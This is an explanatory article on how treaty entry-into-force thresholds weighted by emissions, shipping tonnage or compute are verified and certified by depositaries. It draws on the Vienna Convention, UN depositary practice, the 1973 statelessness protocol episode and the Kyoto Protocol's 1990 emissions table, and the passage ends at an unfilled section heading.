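# How treaty thresholds weighted by emissions, shipping tonnage or compute are certified as met

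## What a weighted threshold is and who declares it met

Most treaties among many states become binding, or enter into force, once enough governments have formally accepted them. The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control of 2003 needed forty acceptances, and the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, needed sixty. Some treaties set a weighted threshold, either in addition to this count or instead of it, which requires the states that have accepted to account together for a given share of some quantity. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change used carbon dioxide emissions, the Ballast Water Management Convention used merchant shipping, and a future treaty on artificial intelligence could use compute, the processing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. An official can check a count from a list of acceptances, but checking a share also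 requires figures for the quantity, which people can dispute.

### From adoption to entry into force

The general rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, concluded in 1969 (FCDO 1980). A treaty begins with adoption, the decision that its text is final. Under article 9, a conference adopts a text by a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule.

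The treaty then opens for signature. For most treaties, signing commits a state to little. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a signatory takes on no positive obligations yet and must only refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The binding step is ratification, a word with two meanings. At home, a parliament or cabinet approves the treaty. Internationally, the head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs a document called the instrument, and the government delivers it to the official who keeps the treaty. Only this delivery, called the deposit, counts towards entry into force. If a parliament has voted in favour but the foreign ministry has not yet sent the instrument, the state adds nothing to the threshold. A state that never signed can usually join in one step, by accession. Acceptance and approval are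 other names for the same commitment, and "ratify" commonly covers all four.

Most treaties add a waiting period after the last required deposit. *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a United Nations handbook for treaty drafters, gives a range of thirty days to twelve months. The wait gives governments time to pass legislation and the UN time to notify everyone.

Which deposit is the last one needed to bring a treaty into force depends on the treaty's terms. Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty enters into force in the manner and on the date that its text provides or its negotiating states agree. If there is no such provision or agreement, every negotiating state must consent to be bound. The UN Secretary-General has never applied this default to a treaty deposited with him. Drafters can therefore make entry into force depend on a share of emissions, tonnage or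 anything else they can describe, but the Convention contains no method for measuring it.

Two further rules make the drafting of the threshold more important. Under Article 24(4), a treaty's clauses on entry into force and on the depositary's functions apply from the moment of adoption, even though the treaty does not yet bind any state. And states cannot use a treaty's own amendment procedure before the treaty is in force. If they find the threshold unworkable while they wait, they have to negotiate a separate agreement to repair it, as the United Nations treaty handbook explains.

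### Depositary, secretariat and data supplier

The depositary keeps the original text, receives the instruments and announces entry into force. Under article 76 of the Vienna Convention, the depositary can be one or more states, an international organisation or its chief administrative officer, and must act impartially. The UN Secretary-General is depositary of more than 550 treaties, and lawyers in the Treaty Section of the UN's Office of Legal Affairs do the work in his name.

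A secretariat is the permanent staff of a treaty or organisation. Its members know the subject, which the depositary's lawyers often do not, and they commonly compile the table of shares. The numbers in that table may come from another source, such as a ministry that reports its country's emissions or a company that keeps a register of ships. The Paris Agreement on climate change splits the work between the secretariat and the depositary, the UN Secretary-General. According to UNFCCC's *Entry into force of the Paris Agreement*, a note by the legal staff of the UN climate secretariat, governments deposit their instruments with the Secretary-General, the secretariat's website lists each country's percentage in a table, and the Secretary-General then notifies governments that the conditions are met and when the agreement takes effect.

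Article 77(1)(f) of the Vienna Convention requires the depositary to make that announcement to the states entitled to join when "the number of signatures or of instruments" needed for entry into force has been received. This wording suits a treaty that needs, for example, forty ratifications, but it does not mention shares, percentages or data. Read literally, it would allow a depositary to count documents and do nothing more.

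The United Nations summary of the Secretary-General's practice as depositary describes a broader task than article 77 does. The depositary normally determines the date on which a treaty enters into force, and to do so must verify that the treaty's conditions have been met, whatever they are. The duty to check the figures for a weighted threshold therefore rests more on practice and the individual treaty than on the words of article 77.

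Certification, the finding that the conditions are met, also has less legal force than it may appear. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, addressed this in its commentary on the 1966 *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, the text from which governments negotiated the Vienna Convention. It thought that any state could challenge the depositary's view of the date, and that the depositary would then have to consult the other interested states because it had no competence to decide the matter itself. It added that notification is not part of entry into force unless the treaty makes it so. A treaty takes effect when its conditions are met, and the depositary's announcement only reports this. The distinction hardly matters for a plain count, since the depositary has all the evidence on file, but for a share, half of the evidence was produced elsewhere, by people who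 may have measured it for some other purpose.

### The test as a formula

Treaties with similar numbers of member states can cover very different shares of world shipping. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, lists for each of its treaties the number of states that have joined and their share of world merchant tonnage. In IMO's *Status of Treaties* (2021), the Nairobi convention on the removal of wrecks had 56 states with 78.05 per cent of the tonnage, while the 2005 protocol on unlawful acts against shipping had 52 states with 39.74 per cent.

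Written out, a weighted threshold is a fraction that has to reach a fixed value:

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in R} h_i}{\sum_{j \in N} h_j} \;\geq\; \theta$$

Here $h_i$ is the amount of the resource that state $i$ holds, $R$ is the set of states that have ratified, $N$ is the set of states whose holdings make up the total, and $\theta$ is the threshold. Most clauses also require a minimum number of ratifying states. $N$ can be smaller than the whole world. The Kyoto clause, for example, divides by the emissions of industrialised countries only.

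Suppose five states negotiate a treaty that needs ratification by at least three states that together hold at least 60 per cent of some resource. At adoption, Ardenia holds 40 units, Belmark 25, Corvia 15, Dunmore 12 and Estoria 8, for a total of 100. Belmark, Corvia and Dunmore ratify. That is enough states, but together they hold only 52 per cent. The table shows what can happen next.

| Situation | Ratifiers' holdings | Total | Share | Met? |
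|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belmark, Corvia and Dunmore have ratified | 52 | 100 | 52% | No |
| Estoria ratifies too, and holdings are as at adoption | 60 | 100 | 60% | Yes |
| Estoria ratifies too, but Ardenia has meanwhile grown from 40 to 60 | 60 | 120 | 50% | No |
| After that, Belmark grows from 25 to 55 | 90 | 150 | 60% | Yes |
| Estoria stays out, and 10 units move from Ardenia to Belmark | 62 | 100 | 62% | Yes |

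If the drafters attached a fixed table of shares settled at adoption, only the first two rows can occur, and Estoria's deposit completes the threshold. If the treaty uses figures that are updated during the wait, the same deposit may fall short because a state outside the treaty has grown. In the fourth row, the treaty passes its threshold although no government has deposited anything, so a depositary who checks the figures only when an instrument arrives would miss it. It is also unclear whether a waiting period of, say, ninety days would begin when Belmark acquired the units, when a statistician recorded them, or when the depositary noticed. In the last row, the numerator changes by itself, as it would if shipowners moved their vessels from one country's register to another's.

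The choice between "at least" and "more than" can matter. The four smaller states in the example hold exactly 60 per cent at adoption, so a threshold of "at least 60 per cent" lets them bring the treaty into force without Ardenia. A 1984 protocol on financing the monitoring of air pollution in Europe required a share that "exceeds forty per cent". If the example treaty required a share that exceeds 60 per cent, Ardenia could block it alone.

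### Why drafters add weight

A state is pivotal if the others cannot reach the threshold without it, which under an "at least" clause happens when its own share is greater than $1 - \theta$. Drafters accept the risk that such a state will block a treaty because, as the United Nations handbook on final clauses explains, the treaty may be of little use unless the states with significant interests in the subject, the main financial contributors or those crucial to carrying it out are parties from the outset. A threshold that only counts states could be met by forty small emitters without any of the large ones. Weighting may also discourage free-riding, which means benefiting from other countries' restraint without sharing the burden. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, observe that minimum participation rules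 are especially common where the temptation to free-ride is strong, and ask why governments that feel it would bind themselves this way. One plausible answer is that no government has to bear the burden until enough others are bound to bear it too. How well this works is less certain. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), an experimental study, starts from the premise that researchers know little about whether such rules help cooperation. The drawback is clearer, since weighted conditions normally delay entry into force and a pivotal state can hold out for concessions or do nothing. The extreme case is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which names 44 states and needs all of them, so each has a veto. Commodity agreements, which typically require large shares of both exporters and importers, also have a poor record. Of the six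 consecutive International Cocoa Agreements between 1972 and the handbook's publication in 2003, five never entered into force definitively, and governments often had to rely on provisional arrangements.

### Five choices in every clause

Drafting a weighted threshold involves choosing the unit, the rule that assigns each unit to a state, the reference date, the source of the figures, and who certifies the result. If the text leaves out one of these choices, someone else makes it.

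The unit can be physical, financial or political. The copper and jute study groups, two small intergovernmental bodies, used trade in their commodities. The Food Aid Convention of 1999 used the amounts of aid governments had promised. The air pollution protocol used UN assessment rates, the percentages by which governments share the UN's budget. The International Tropical Timber Agreement of 2006 used two units in one clause, weighting producing countries by their votes under the agreement and consuming countries by the volume of timber they import. A treaty can name a unit without defining it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on substances that deplete the ozone layer, required states representing two thirds of "estimated global consumption" of the controlled substances, but its drafters never defined that phrase.

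Attribution is harder when a unit is connected with more than one country. Traded goods, for example, have both an exporter and an importer. The cocoa agreement of 2001 set a separate test for each side, 80 per cent of exports and 60 per cent of imports, while the jute group added imports and exports together, so one bale can be counted twice. A ship may fly the flag of one state and belong to a company in another. Organisations such as the European Union raise a similar problem, because an organisation and its members may all deposit instruments. The Montreal and Kyoto protocols both provide that the organisation's instrument does not count in addition to those of its members.

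A reference date can be a year named in the clause, as with 1986 for the Montreal Protocol and 2005 for timber imports. Where the clause names none, the closest guide is how the Secretary-General treats amendments that need the consent of two thirds of a treaty's parties. This could mean two thirds of the parties when the amendment was adopted or at any later moment. According to the United Nations treaty handbook, the Secretary-General uses the later moment, a method known as the current time approach, which was already in use in 1973. States that join before the amendment enters into force therefore enlarge the denominator. This practice concerns counts of states, so it is only an analogy for thresholds weighted by a resource, but it suggests that a depositary would lean towards current data when the treaty gives no date.

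The figures are easiest to check when they are in the treaty itself. The cocoa, copper and jute agreements list countries' trade shares in annexes, so anyone can add them up. The nuclear test ban treaty used outside data once, from the International Atomic Energy Agency, to help decide which states to list, and nobody needed the data after that. The Montreal Protocol named no source for its figures and left the unit undefined. The Secretary-General delayed his announcement until he had confirmation, based on information from the parties, that the ratifying states had passed the threshold.

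The depositary certifies that a threshold has been met unless the drafters arrange otherwise, as a few have. Under the 1983 statutes of the International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology, at least 24 ratifying states, including the host, had to satisfy themselves that the centre had enough money and then notify the depositary. The cocoa agreement went further by letting the governments that had already joined meet and put it into force among themselves if the percentages were not reached in time. They did so in London on 4 June 2003, with effect from 1 October.

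## How the UN Secretary-General verifies a threshold, and what a mistaken announcement does

The Secretary-General rarely gets the kind of help that the 2001 cocoa agreement gave him. For most treaties, he has to work out for himself whether the conditions are met and on what day. The *Summary of Practice of the Secretary-General as Depositary of Multilateral Treaties* (1999) is the main account of how he does this. Its text dates from 1994, and later errata leave the chapter on entry into force unchanged. Its rules on dates are exact. If a treaty takes effect on the thirtieth day following a deposit, the count starts the next day, so a deposit on 15 March brings the treaty into force on 14 April. If the wait is three months, a deposit on 31 March brings it into force on 30 June, because June has no thirty-first day. There are no comparable rules for thresholds based on shares, only a handful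 of cases, and the Secretary-General took his figures from a different source each time.

### Tonnage, budget rates and ozone chemicals

The oldest case is the 1948 convention that created the Intergovernmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO), now the IMO. Article 60 required 21 states to join, including seven with at least a million gross tons of shipping each. Each fleet was measured against a fixed tonnage, not a share of the world total, so growth in other fleets could not make the threshold harder to meet, and errors in tonnage figures mattered only for states close to a million tons.

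When the twenty-first instrument arrived, the Secretary-General checked the list against the tonnage data he had. He told the chairman of IMCO's Preparatory Committee that he intended to announce entry into force on that basis, and he notified governments after the chairman confirmed the data. The convention took effect on 17 March 1958, ten years after its adoption. Article 61 made the Secretary-General responsible for informing states of the date, and the chairman's confirmation seems to have been an extra precaution, taken while an error would still have been easy to correct. Article 60 did not specify whether a state "has" the ships on its register or those its nationals own, a question that the International Court of Justice considered in 1960 in relation to another article of the same convention.

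The UN already had the figures needed to check the threshold in the 1984 protocol on financing EMEP, the programme that monitors air pollution across Europe. The protocol needed at least nineteen ratifications from within the programme's area, by states and organisations whose combined UN assessment rates exceeded 40 per cent. The Secretary-General still had to decide which states to count. Canada and the United States could deposit instruments, but these did not count towards the threshold because both countries lie outside the area. Switzerland counted even though it was not then a UN member, because the UN assessed observer states on the same basis as members.

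Excluding North America made the threshold harder to meet than it looks. The denominator is the whole UN budget, so it includes the American and Canadian shares even though neither country can add to the numerator. If the states inside the area paid 70 per cent of the budget (an invented figure), the protocol would have needed ratifiers with more than 40/70, or about 57 per cent, of the area's combined share.

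The Montreal Protocol was harder, because the consumption data that the Secretary-General obtained from the parties could establish only the numerator. Article 16 fixed a calendar date, 1 January 1989, provided that at least eleven ratifiers with two thirds of consumption had deposited instruments. Enough instruments arrived in time, but the denominator also included countries that had not ratified, and the parties could only estimate what those countries used. With $P$ for the parties' consumption and $N$ for everyone else's, the condition is

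$$\frac{P}{P+N} \geq \frac{2}{3} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad N \leq \frac{P}{2}$$

The Secretary-General therefore needed only good grounds for believing that all the other countries together used no more than half as much as the parties, not an exact world total. A rough estimate would do if the parties were well past two thirds, but if they were close to it, small errors in $N$ would decide whether he found the threshold met. A similar difficulty led to a recount of world tonnage for IMO's ballast water convention in 2015 and 2016.

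### Annexed shares and the meeting that follows a failure

The Secretary-General had much less to establish under the International Cocoa Agreement of 1980. To enter into force, the agreement needed at least five exporting countries with 80 per cent of the exports of the countries listed in one annex, and importing countries with 70 per cent of the imports set out in another. The annexes made the shares easy to add up. They also fixed which countries counted, so exports from a country missing from the exporters' annex did not affect the result.

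The agreement was to enter into force on 1 April 1981 or within the following two months. With a deadline like this, the depositary may also have to determine that the threshold was not reached in time. The Sixth International Tin Agreement of 1981 provided for that outcome in two stages. If it was not definitively in force by 1 July 1982, it could enter into force provisionally with 65 per cent of production and 65 per cent of consumption, again using annexed figures. At this stage the Secretary-General counted notifications as well as instruments, so a government that was not ready to ratify could add its whole share by notifying him that it would apply the agreement provisionally.

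If the percentages still fell short, the Secretary-General had to invite the governments that had accepted the agreement, or promised to apply it provisionally, to a meeting like the one that later rescued the 2001 cocoa agreement. Those governments could bring all or part of the agreement into force, definitively or provisionally. Other signatories and members of the previous tin agreement could attend as observers. Nobody had to verify a share at that point, since governments with 40 per cent of production could go ahead if they wished. Under this kind of fallback, willing governments can proceed without meeting the threshold, but they have to decide a second time, after they have seen who stayed out.

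The constitution of the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) required every state to make the second decision. At least 80 states that had deposited instruments had to consult each other and notify the Secretary-General that they agreed to the constitution's entry into force. A state that had deposited an instrument but had not joined this notification became a party only when it sent its own. The joint notification for the genetic engineering centre, by contrast, made a party of every state that had deposited an instrument. According to the United Nations summary, the effect differed because this notification only confirmed the centre's funding.

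### Instruments that other states dispute

The Secretary-General, as depositary, has to know which instruments count before he can add up shares. The Genocide Convention needed twenty to enter into force, and in 1950 he could not tell whether it had enough. Some states had ratified with reservations, which exclude or change part of a treaty for the state making them, and other governments had objected. He reported this to the General Assembly, which asked the International Court of Justice for advice. In January 1952, after the Court had answered, the Assembly told him to accept instruments with reservations for later treaties, circulate the reservations and objections, and leave governments to judge their legal effect.

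At first, when a treaty reached the required number only by counting disputed instruments, the Secretary-General announced its entry into force on condition that no contracting party objected within 90 days to counting them. No state ever objected. The window delayed registration, so the Convention on the High Seas, which entered into force on 30 September 1962, was not registered with the UN until 1 January 1963. The UN's lawyers also came to think that withholding an announcement was as much a judgement as making one. The Secretary-General dropped the window and has since counted every instrument he has accepted for deposit, even if another state objects to a reservation in it.

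This kind of neutrality works because each instrument adds one to the count. With a weighted threshold, the depositary can still accept an instrument without judging it, but he cannot add a disputed tonnage or consumption figure without choosing a number. The 90-day window is perhaps a better model for disputed figures than it was for disputed reservations, because a government that knows its own fleet or consumption can check a provisional total in that time and may have good reason to.

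### Whether the announcement creates entry into force

The International Law Commission's view of the depositary's notice rests on an argument with three premises:

1. A treaty enters into force in the manner and on the date that its text provides.
2. The text normally makes that date depend on deposits and, for a weighted threshold, on the share that the depositing states hold. It does not mention the depositary's notice.
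3. The depositary has a duty to inform governments, but no power to settle a dispute about the date.

If the premises hold, whether a treaty is in force depends only on whether its conditions have been met, so an oversight or a mistaken announcement by the depositary does not change it. The UN's notices fit this view. A recent one reports, as a past event, that the conditions for the UN convention on the judicial sale of ships "were met" on 21 August 2025.

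Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty enters into force in the manner and on the date that it provides or the negotiating states agree. Most treaties make this depend on whether their conditions have been met, not on the depositary's notice. An exception is a 1971 convention against record piracy. A state that joins it after the fifth instrument is bound three months after the head of the World Intellectual Property Organization informs other governments of the state's deposit. The depositary's decision can also matter when the threshold refers to an estimate. A fleet has a size whether or not anyone measures it, but "estimated global consumption" does not exist until somebody has made the estimate. If two competent estimates fall on either side of two thirds, there may be no independent fact to report, and the depositary's choice between them would partly determine whether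 the treaty enters into force.

### The announcement of 1973

The best test of the argument is a treaty whose threshold was a simple count of states. The League of Nations' *Special Protocol Concerning Statelessness* (1930) obliged a state to take back a former national who had become stateless abroad and was permanently destitute or had served a prison sentence there. Under articles 9 and 10, the Secretary-General had to draw up a formal record, or procès-verbal, as soon as ten states had joined, and the Protocol would enter into force on the ninetieth day after that record. By 1973 the UN had inherited the League's treaties, and the Protocol had nine instruments. One of them came from the Republic of China, whose UN seat had passed to the People's Republic in 1971.

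| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 February 1935 | The Republic of China deposits its instrument |
| 29 September 1972 | The People's Republic informs the UN that it will review treaties ratified before 1949 |
| 25 May 1973 | Fiji deposits the apparent tenth instrument |
| About 13 July 1973 | The Secretary-General draws up the procès-verbal |
| 12 September 1973 | The UN receives China's message that the Protocol does not bind it |
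| 11 October 1973 | Announced date of entry into force |
| 1 December 1998 | Zimbabwe deposits an instrument |
| About 16 December 2003 | The Secretary-General draws up a new procès-verbal |
| 15 March 2004 | The Protocol enters into force |

The two approximate dates come from counting back ninety days from the dates of entry into force. China's 1972 letter appears in the United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties in respect of which the Secretary-General Performs Depositary Functions* (1974), an annual list of treaties and their parties. In its 1973 message, the Chinese government called the 1935 ratification the act of a "defunct" government and considered the instrument null and void. The Secretary-General then decided that the conditions had never been met and sent governments a second notice to that effect.

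This case supports the argument more strongly than an ordinary treaty would, because article 10 made the procès-verbal itself part of the trigger for entry into force. The Secretary-General's document therefore had more legal force than a normal announcement, yet it still could not bring the Protocol into force without ten valid instruments. An ordinary notice should be able to do even less. Giving the depositary's document a role in the trigger also delayed entry into force. Zimbabwe's deposit brought the number back to ten in December 1998. If the ninety days had run from that deposit, the Protocol would have been in force on 1 March 1999, but it had to wait another five years for the procès-verbal.

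The mistaken date also survived in print. The British government published the Protocol in its treaty series in October 1973. The American Society of International Law reprinted that text in 1974 as *Special Protocol Concerning Statelessness*, with a footnote giving 11 October 1973 as the date of entry into force.

### Withdrawing an instrument before and after the threshold

The Secretary-General's 1973 announcement was less clearly wrong when he made it than the outcome suggests. He normally lets a state withdraw its instrument until the treaty enters into force, on the understanding that no state is definitely bound before then. Greece, for example, withdrew its acceptance of the IMCO convention in March 1952 and accepted again in 1958, this time with a reservation. The Vienna conference on the law of treaties did not address such withdrawals.

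A state that withdraws before a treaty has met its conditions for entry into force no longer counts toward them. A withdrawal after the conditions are met does not delay entry into force. For example, a treaty that needed twenty instruments and lost one during the waiting period still enters into force among the other nineteen states. The Secretary-General applies the same distinction to a state that ceases to exist.

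China's message arrived about two months after the procès-verbal. The UN treated it as the withdrawal of an instrument, according to *Protocole spécial relatif à l'apatridie*, the French entry for the Protocol in the UN's treaty collection. Under the usual rule, a withdrawal at that stage would still have let the Protocol enter into force on 11 October among the remaining nine. The Secretary-General's decision makes sense only if the Chinese instrument had already stopped counting before Fiji's deposit.

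There is some basis for that. China's letter of 1972 had put all its pre-1949 ratifications in doubt almost eight months before Fiji acted, and a cautious depositary might have asked Beijing about the 1935 instrument before counting it. But a change of government does not normally release a state from treaties its predecessors accepted, and in 1935 the Republic was China's recognised government. If any new government could cancel an old instrument retroactively, any announcement could later turn out to be mistaken. The 1973 decision is therefore good authority for the rule that a mistaken notice has no force of its own, but a weak precedent for deciding what makes a notice mistaken.

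The withdrawal rule can do more harm when states carry different weights. In the five-state example, Belmark, Corvia, Dunmore and Estoria reach the threshold with exactly 60 per cent. If Belmark withdraws during the waiting period, the treaty still enters into force, but among states that hold only 35 per cent. Losing one state hardly affects a treaty that requires twenty, but it can remove most of what the drafters wanted a weighted threshold to guarantee. Drafters could prevent this by requiring the parties to hold the share on the day of entry into force as well as on the day of the last deposit, though a state outside the treaty could then push them below the threshold by increasing its own share during the wait.

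An error about when the threshold was reached also affects states that join later. The 1974 convention on a code of conduct for liner conferences, which are cartels of shipping lines, was to enter into force six months after 24 states with 25 per cent of world tonnage had joined. For a state that joined "thereafter", it would enter into force six months after that state joined. The text did not make clear whether "thereafter" meant after the threshold was reached or after the treaty entered into force, and the Secretary-General takes it to mean after the threshold was reached. If he dates the threshold a month too early, a state that joins during that month also gets the wrong starting date.

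### When a state and the depositary disagree

China and the Secretary-General resolved their difference by correspondence. The Vienna Convention provides a procedure for differences that letters do not settle. Under article 77(2), the depositary must bring any difference with a state over the performance of his functions to the attention of the signatories and contracting states or, where appropriate, of the competent organ of the international organisation concerned. The article sets no deadline, does not suspend an announcement already made, and does not provide for disagreement among the governments consulted.

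The UN had used both routes before the Convention existed. The Secretary-General referred a question about the Genocide Convention to the General Assembly. In June 1948 he told the parties to the constitution of the World Health Organization that he could not decide whether the United States had joined, because its instrument contained a reservation. He announced American membership only after the World Health Assembly, which had the power to interpret the constitution, unanimously accepted the reservation.

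Disputes over entry into force are harder to refer, because a new treaty usually has no organ of its own until it is in force. The depositary must turn to the General Assembly, the organisation that sponsored the negotiations, or a temporary body such as IMCO's Preparatory Committee. It is also unclear how far article 77(2) covers disputes about data. Verifying the conditions is one of the depositary's functions, so the article clearly covers a complaint that he misread a table. A complaint that a secretariat or private register supplied the wrong number is less obviously about his functions, and a strict lawyer could argue that he performed them correctly on the figures he received.

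The UN also tries to catch such problems before a treaty is adopted. A bulletin that the Secretary-General issued in August 2001, reproduced in the UN's handbook on final clauses, requires any UN department preparing a treaty for deposit with him to send the draft final clauses to the Treaty Section for comment before the wording is settled. The lawyers who will later verify a threshold can then ask where the figures will come from while negotiators can still change the text. However, the requirement applies to UN offices, and the governments negotiating the treaty can ignore the advice.

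## The Kyoto Protocol's fixed table of 1990 emissions

The negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol decided where their figures would come from before they adopted the text. Governments concluded the Protocol in December 1997 under the UN climate convention of 1992. It limits the greenhouse gas emissions of the countries in Annex I to that convention, a list of industrialised states that includes Russia and much of eastern Europe. UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on Its Third Session* (1998) contains the text. Under article 25(1), the Protocol would enter into force on the ninetieth day after at least 55 parties to the convention had deposited instruments, including Annex I parties that accounted for at least 55 per cent of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

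Article 25(2) defines the group's total 1990 emissions as the amount that Annex I parties had reported by 11 December 1997, the date of adoption, in their first national communications (the reports on emissions and climate policy that the convention requires). Better estimates submitted after that date could not change any state's weight.

### How the negotiators settled on 55 per cent

In *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol*, a history written for the climate secretariat, Depledge (2000) describes a much looser version of the clause, in the draft that the chairman, Raúl Estrada-Oyuela of Argentina, circulated in October 1997. It required 50 parties whose 1990 emissions, as stated in their most recent national communications, came to three gigatonnes of carbon, a little under half the world total. But developing countries had not officially reported their emissions, so nobody could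 have calculated a world share from official figures. A technical review suggested admitting other "authoritative" data. At Kyoto the negotiators instead limited the calculation to Annex I and to figures that governments had supplied themselves, so that nobody could challenge the authority of the numbers.

Negotiators then argued about the percentage. Japan and Canada wanted 75 per cent, while the developing countries' group, the G-77 and China, wanted no more than 50. Estrada insisted on a footnote warning ministers that 75 per cent would give one party a veto. The footnote did not name the United States, but no other country's emissions were large enough. He set the figure at 60 per cent in the next draft and 55 in the last. In the closing session Canada asked for 65 and Japan for 60, but he ruled that there was no consensus to change his figure. He also promised a table that would "give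 certainty" to the numbers.

### A table outside the treaty

The conference decided on 11 December to annex the table to its report, according to UNFCCC's record of the proceedings. The secretariat compiled the table from its documents on the first national communications and published it at the end of an addendum, FCCC/CP/1997/7/Add.1, dated 25 March 1998, nine days after the Protocol opened for signature.

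The Protocol has two annexes, one listing gases and sectors and the other listing each country's emission limit, and article 21 makes both an integral part of the treaty. The table is not one of them, and a printed edition, *The Kyoto Protocol*, puts it among the items that "do not form part of the Kyoto Protocol". Writers often call it an annex, probably because the official printed text includes it.

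The difference would have mattered if the secretariat had made a copying error. Article 25(2) refers to the amounts that governments reported, and the table is only evidence of those amounts, so the secretariat could have corrected the error without an amendment. The two also differed slightly, because one of the three documents behind the table, a compilation by UNFCCC (1997), included updated figures that some governments had given to the teams reviewing their first communications. A strict lawyer could have asked whether these were amounts reported "in" the communications, but the question would have mattered only if the result had been close.

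The table lists 34 parties with a total of 13,728,306 gigagrams of carbon dioxide, or about 13.7 billion tonnes. The United States has 36.1 per cent, Russia 17.4, Japan 8.5, Germany 7.4 and the United Kingdom 4.3. Canada, Italy, Poland and France have around 3 per cent each. The fifteen states that then made up the European Community have 24.2 per cent between them.

According to a footnote, the secretariat left out emissions and removals from land-use change and forestry because governments had reported them in different ways. A country whose forests absorbed a lot of carbon dioxide therefore has the same weight as one with equal emissions and no forests. Under the reporting guidelines that the Kyoto conference reaffirmed, governments report emissions from international shipping and aviation fuel separately from their national totals, which avoids having to assign them to any state.

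### Who could block the Protocol

When governments adopted the Protocol, no state was pivotal. Blocking it alone would have taken more than 45 per cent of the emissions, and the largest share was 36.1. That changed in 2001, when President George W. Bush withdrew American support. Without the United States the other 33 parties held 63.9 per cent, which was enough. Without Russia as well, they fell short:

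$$\frac{13{,}728{,}306 - 4{,}957{,}022 - 2{,}388{,}720}{13{,}728{,}306} = \frac{6{,}382{,}564}{13{,}728{,}306} \approx 46.5\%$$

The American withdrawal left 8.9 percentage points to spare, so any other state with a larger share could block entry into force alone. Only Russia's share was large enough, and Japan's fell short by less than half a point. Australia also stayed out until December 2007, and the loss of its 2.1 per cent reduced the margin to 6.8 points, which put Japan and Germany in the same position as Russia. Both had deposited their instruments by June 2002, however, and so had little left to bargain with. Russia's leverage came from its size and from being the last large emitter still undecided.

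On the table's figures, the United States and either the European Union or Russia could together have prevented entry into force. The European Union and Russia could not have done so by themselves, because the fifteen Community members and Russia hold 41.6 per cent, leaving the others with 58.4 per cent, enough to meet the threshold. Depledge writes that any two of these three largest emitters could have prevented entry into force, which would have been correct at the 60 per cent threshold of the previous draft.

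The other percentages that negotiators proposed would have had the following effects.

| Threshold | Who wanted it | Reachable without the United States? | Reachable without the United States and Russia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | G-77 and China, as a maximum | Yes | No |
| 55% | Adopted | Yes | No |
| 60% | Japan, in the closing session | Yes | No |
| 65% | Canada, in the closing session | No | No |
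| 75% | Japan and Canada, earlier | No | No |

Russia's ratification would have been necessary at any threshold above 46.5 per cent, so even the developing countries' figure would have left the Protocol dependent on Russia. Under Canada's proposed threshold of 65 per cent, the withdrawal of the United States in 2001 would have made entry into force impossible, leaving the remaining countries about one percentage point short. Estrada could not have known which large emitter would leave, but the treaty could enter into force without the United States because he preferred a lower number.

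### From Romania to Russia

The United Nations treaty record gives the date of every deposit. Adding up the table's figures in that order produces the running total.

| Date | Deposits | Share of 1990 emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March 2001 | Romania | 1.2% |
| 15 November 2001 | Czech Republic | 2.5% |
| 23 May 2002 | Iceland, the 55th instrument | 2.5% |
| 30 and 31 May 2002 | Norway, Slovakia and the fifteen Community members | 27.4% |
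| 4 June 2002 | Japan | 36.0% |
| July to October 2002 | Latvia, Bulgaria, Hungary, Estonia | 37.5% |
| December 2002 | Poland, Canada, New Zealand | 44.1% |
| 9 July 2003 | Switzerland | 44.4% |
| 18 November 2004 | Russia | 61.8% |

Iceland's deposit met the first condition. The ratifying states then accounted for 2.5 per cent of the emissions that the Protocol was meant to limit. If a count of 55 states had been the only condition, the Protocol would have entered into force that August among 52 states with no weight in the table and three with very little. The second condition took another two and a half years to meet. After Switzerland's deposit, it could be met only if the United States or Russia ratified, and either one's emissions would have been enough.

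Russia's ambassador to the UN handed the instrument of ratification to Secretary-General Kofi Annan in Nairobi, where the Security Council was meeting. According to the United Nations' *Entry into Force of Kyoto Protocol, Following Russia’s Ratification, Historic Step Forward* (2004), Annan announced the same day that the Protocol would take effect on 16 February 2005. Checking the threshold required only addition, which anyone could have done in advance, whereas the Montreal Protocol's threshold required estimates.

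Some documents give figures that differ slightly from those in the fixed table. UNFCCC's *Status of ratification of the Convention and its Kyoto Protocol* (2005) gives the final total as 61.6 per cent, compared with 61.8 per cent when calculated from the gigagram figures, because it adds percentages that the secretariat had rounded to one decimal place. *Political History of the Kyoto Protocol* (2003), an article published before the Protocol entered into force, puts Russia's share at 17.9 per cent instead of 17.4. Neither difference affected the result, but 0.2 percentage points could decide a closer case, so a clause with a percentage threshold should probably state that the unrounded amounts count.

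Article 25(3) also avoids the ambiguity of "thereafter" in the liner conference convention by setting a separate ninety-day wait for any state that ratifies after the conditions "have been fulfilled". Liechtenstein and Indonesia deposited their instruments on 3 December 2004, during the general waiting period, so the Protocol took effect for them on 3 March 2005, about two weeks after it did for states that had ratified earlier.

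### What Russia gained

UNFCCC's *Russia's Ratification of the Kyoto Climate Treaty "Historic" Says Kofi Annan* (2004) reports that President Vladimir Putin acknowledged the Protocol would have consequences for Russia's social and economic development, and justified ratification as important for international cooperation.

Russia's limit of 100 per cent of 1990 emissions, and its right to sell any allowance it did not use, were already in the 1997 text, agreed when governments still expected the United States to take part and Russia was not yet pivotal. Two concessions came after the American withdrawal. At Marrakesh in November 2001, governments nearly doubled the credit that Russia could claim for carbon absorbed by its managed forests. In May 2004, six months before Russia deposited its ratification, the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.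 The order of events fits a bargain, and other governments had reason to want one because they needed Russia to meet the threshold. This does not establish how much either concession influenced Russia's decision, and the release mentions neither.

### Parties with no weight

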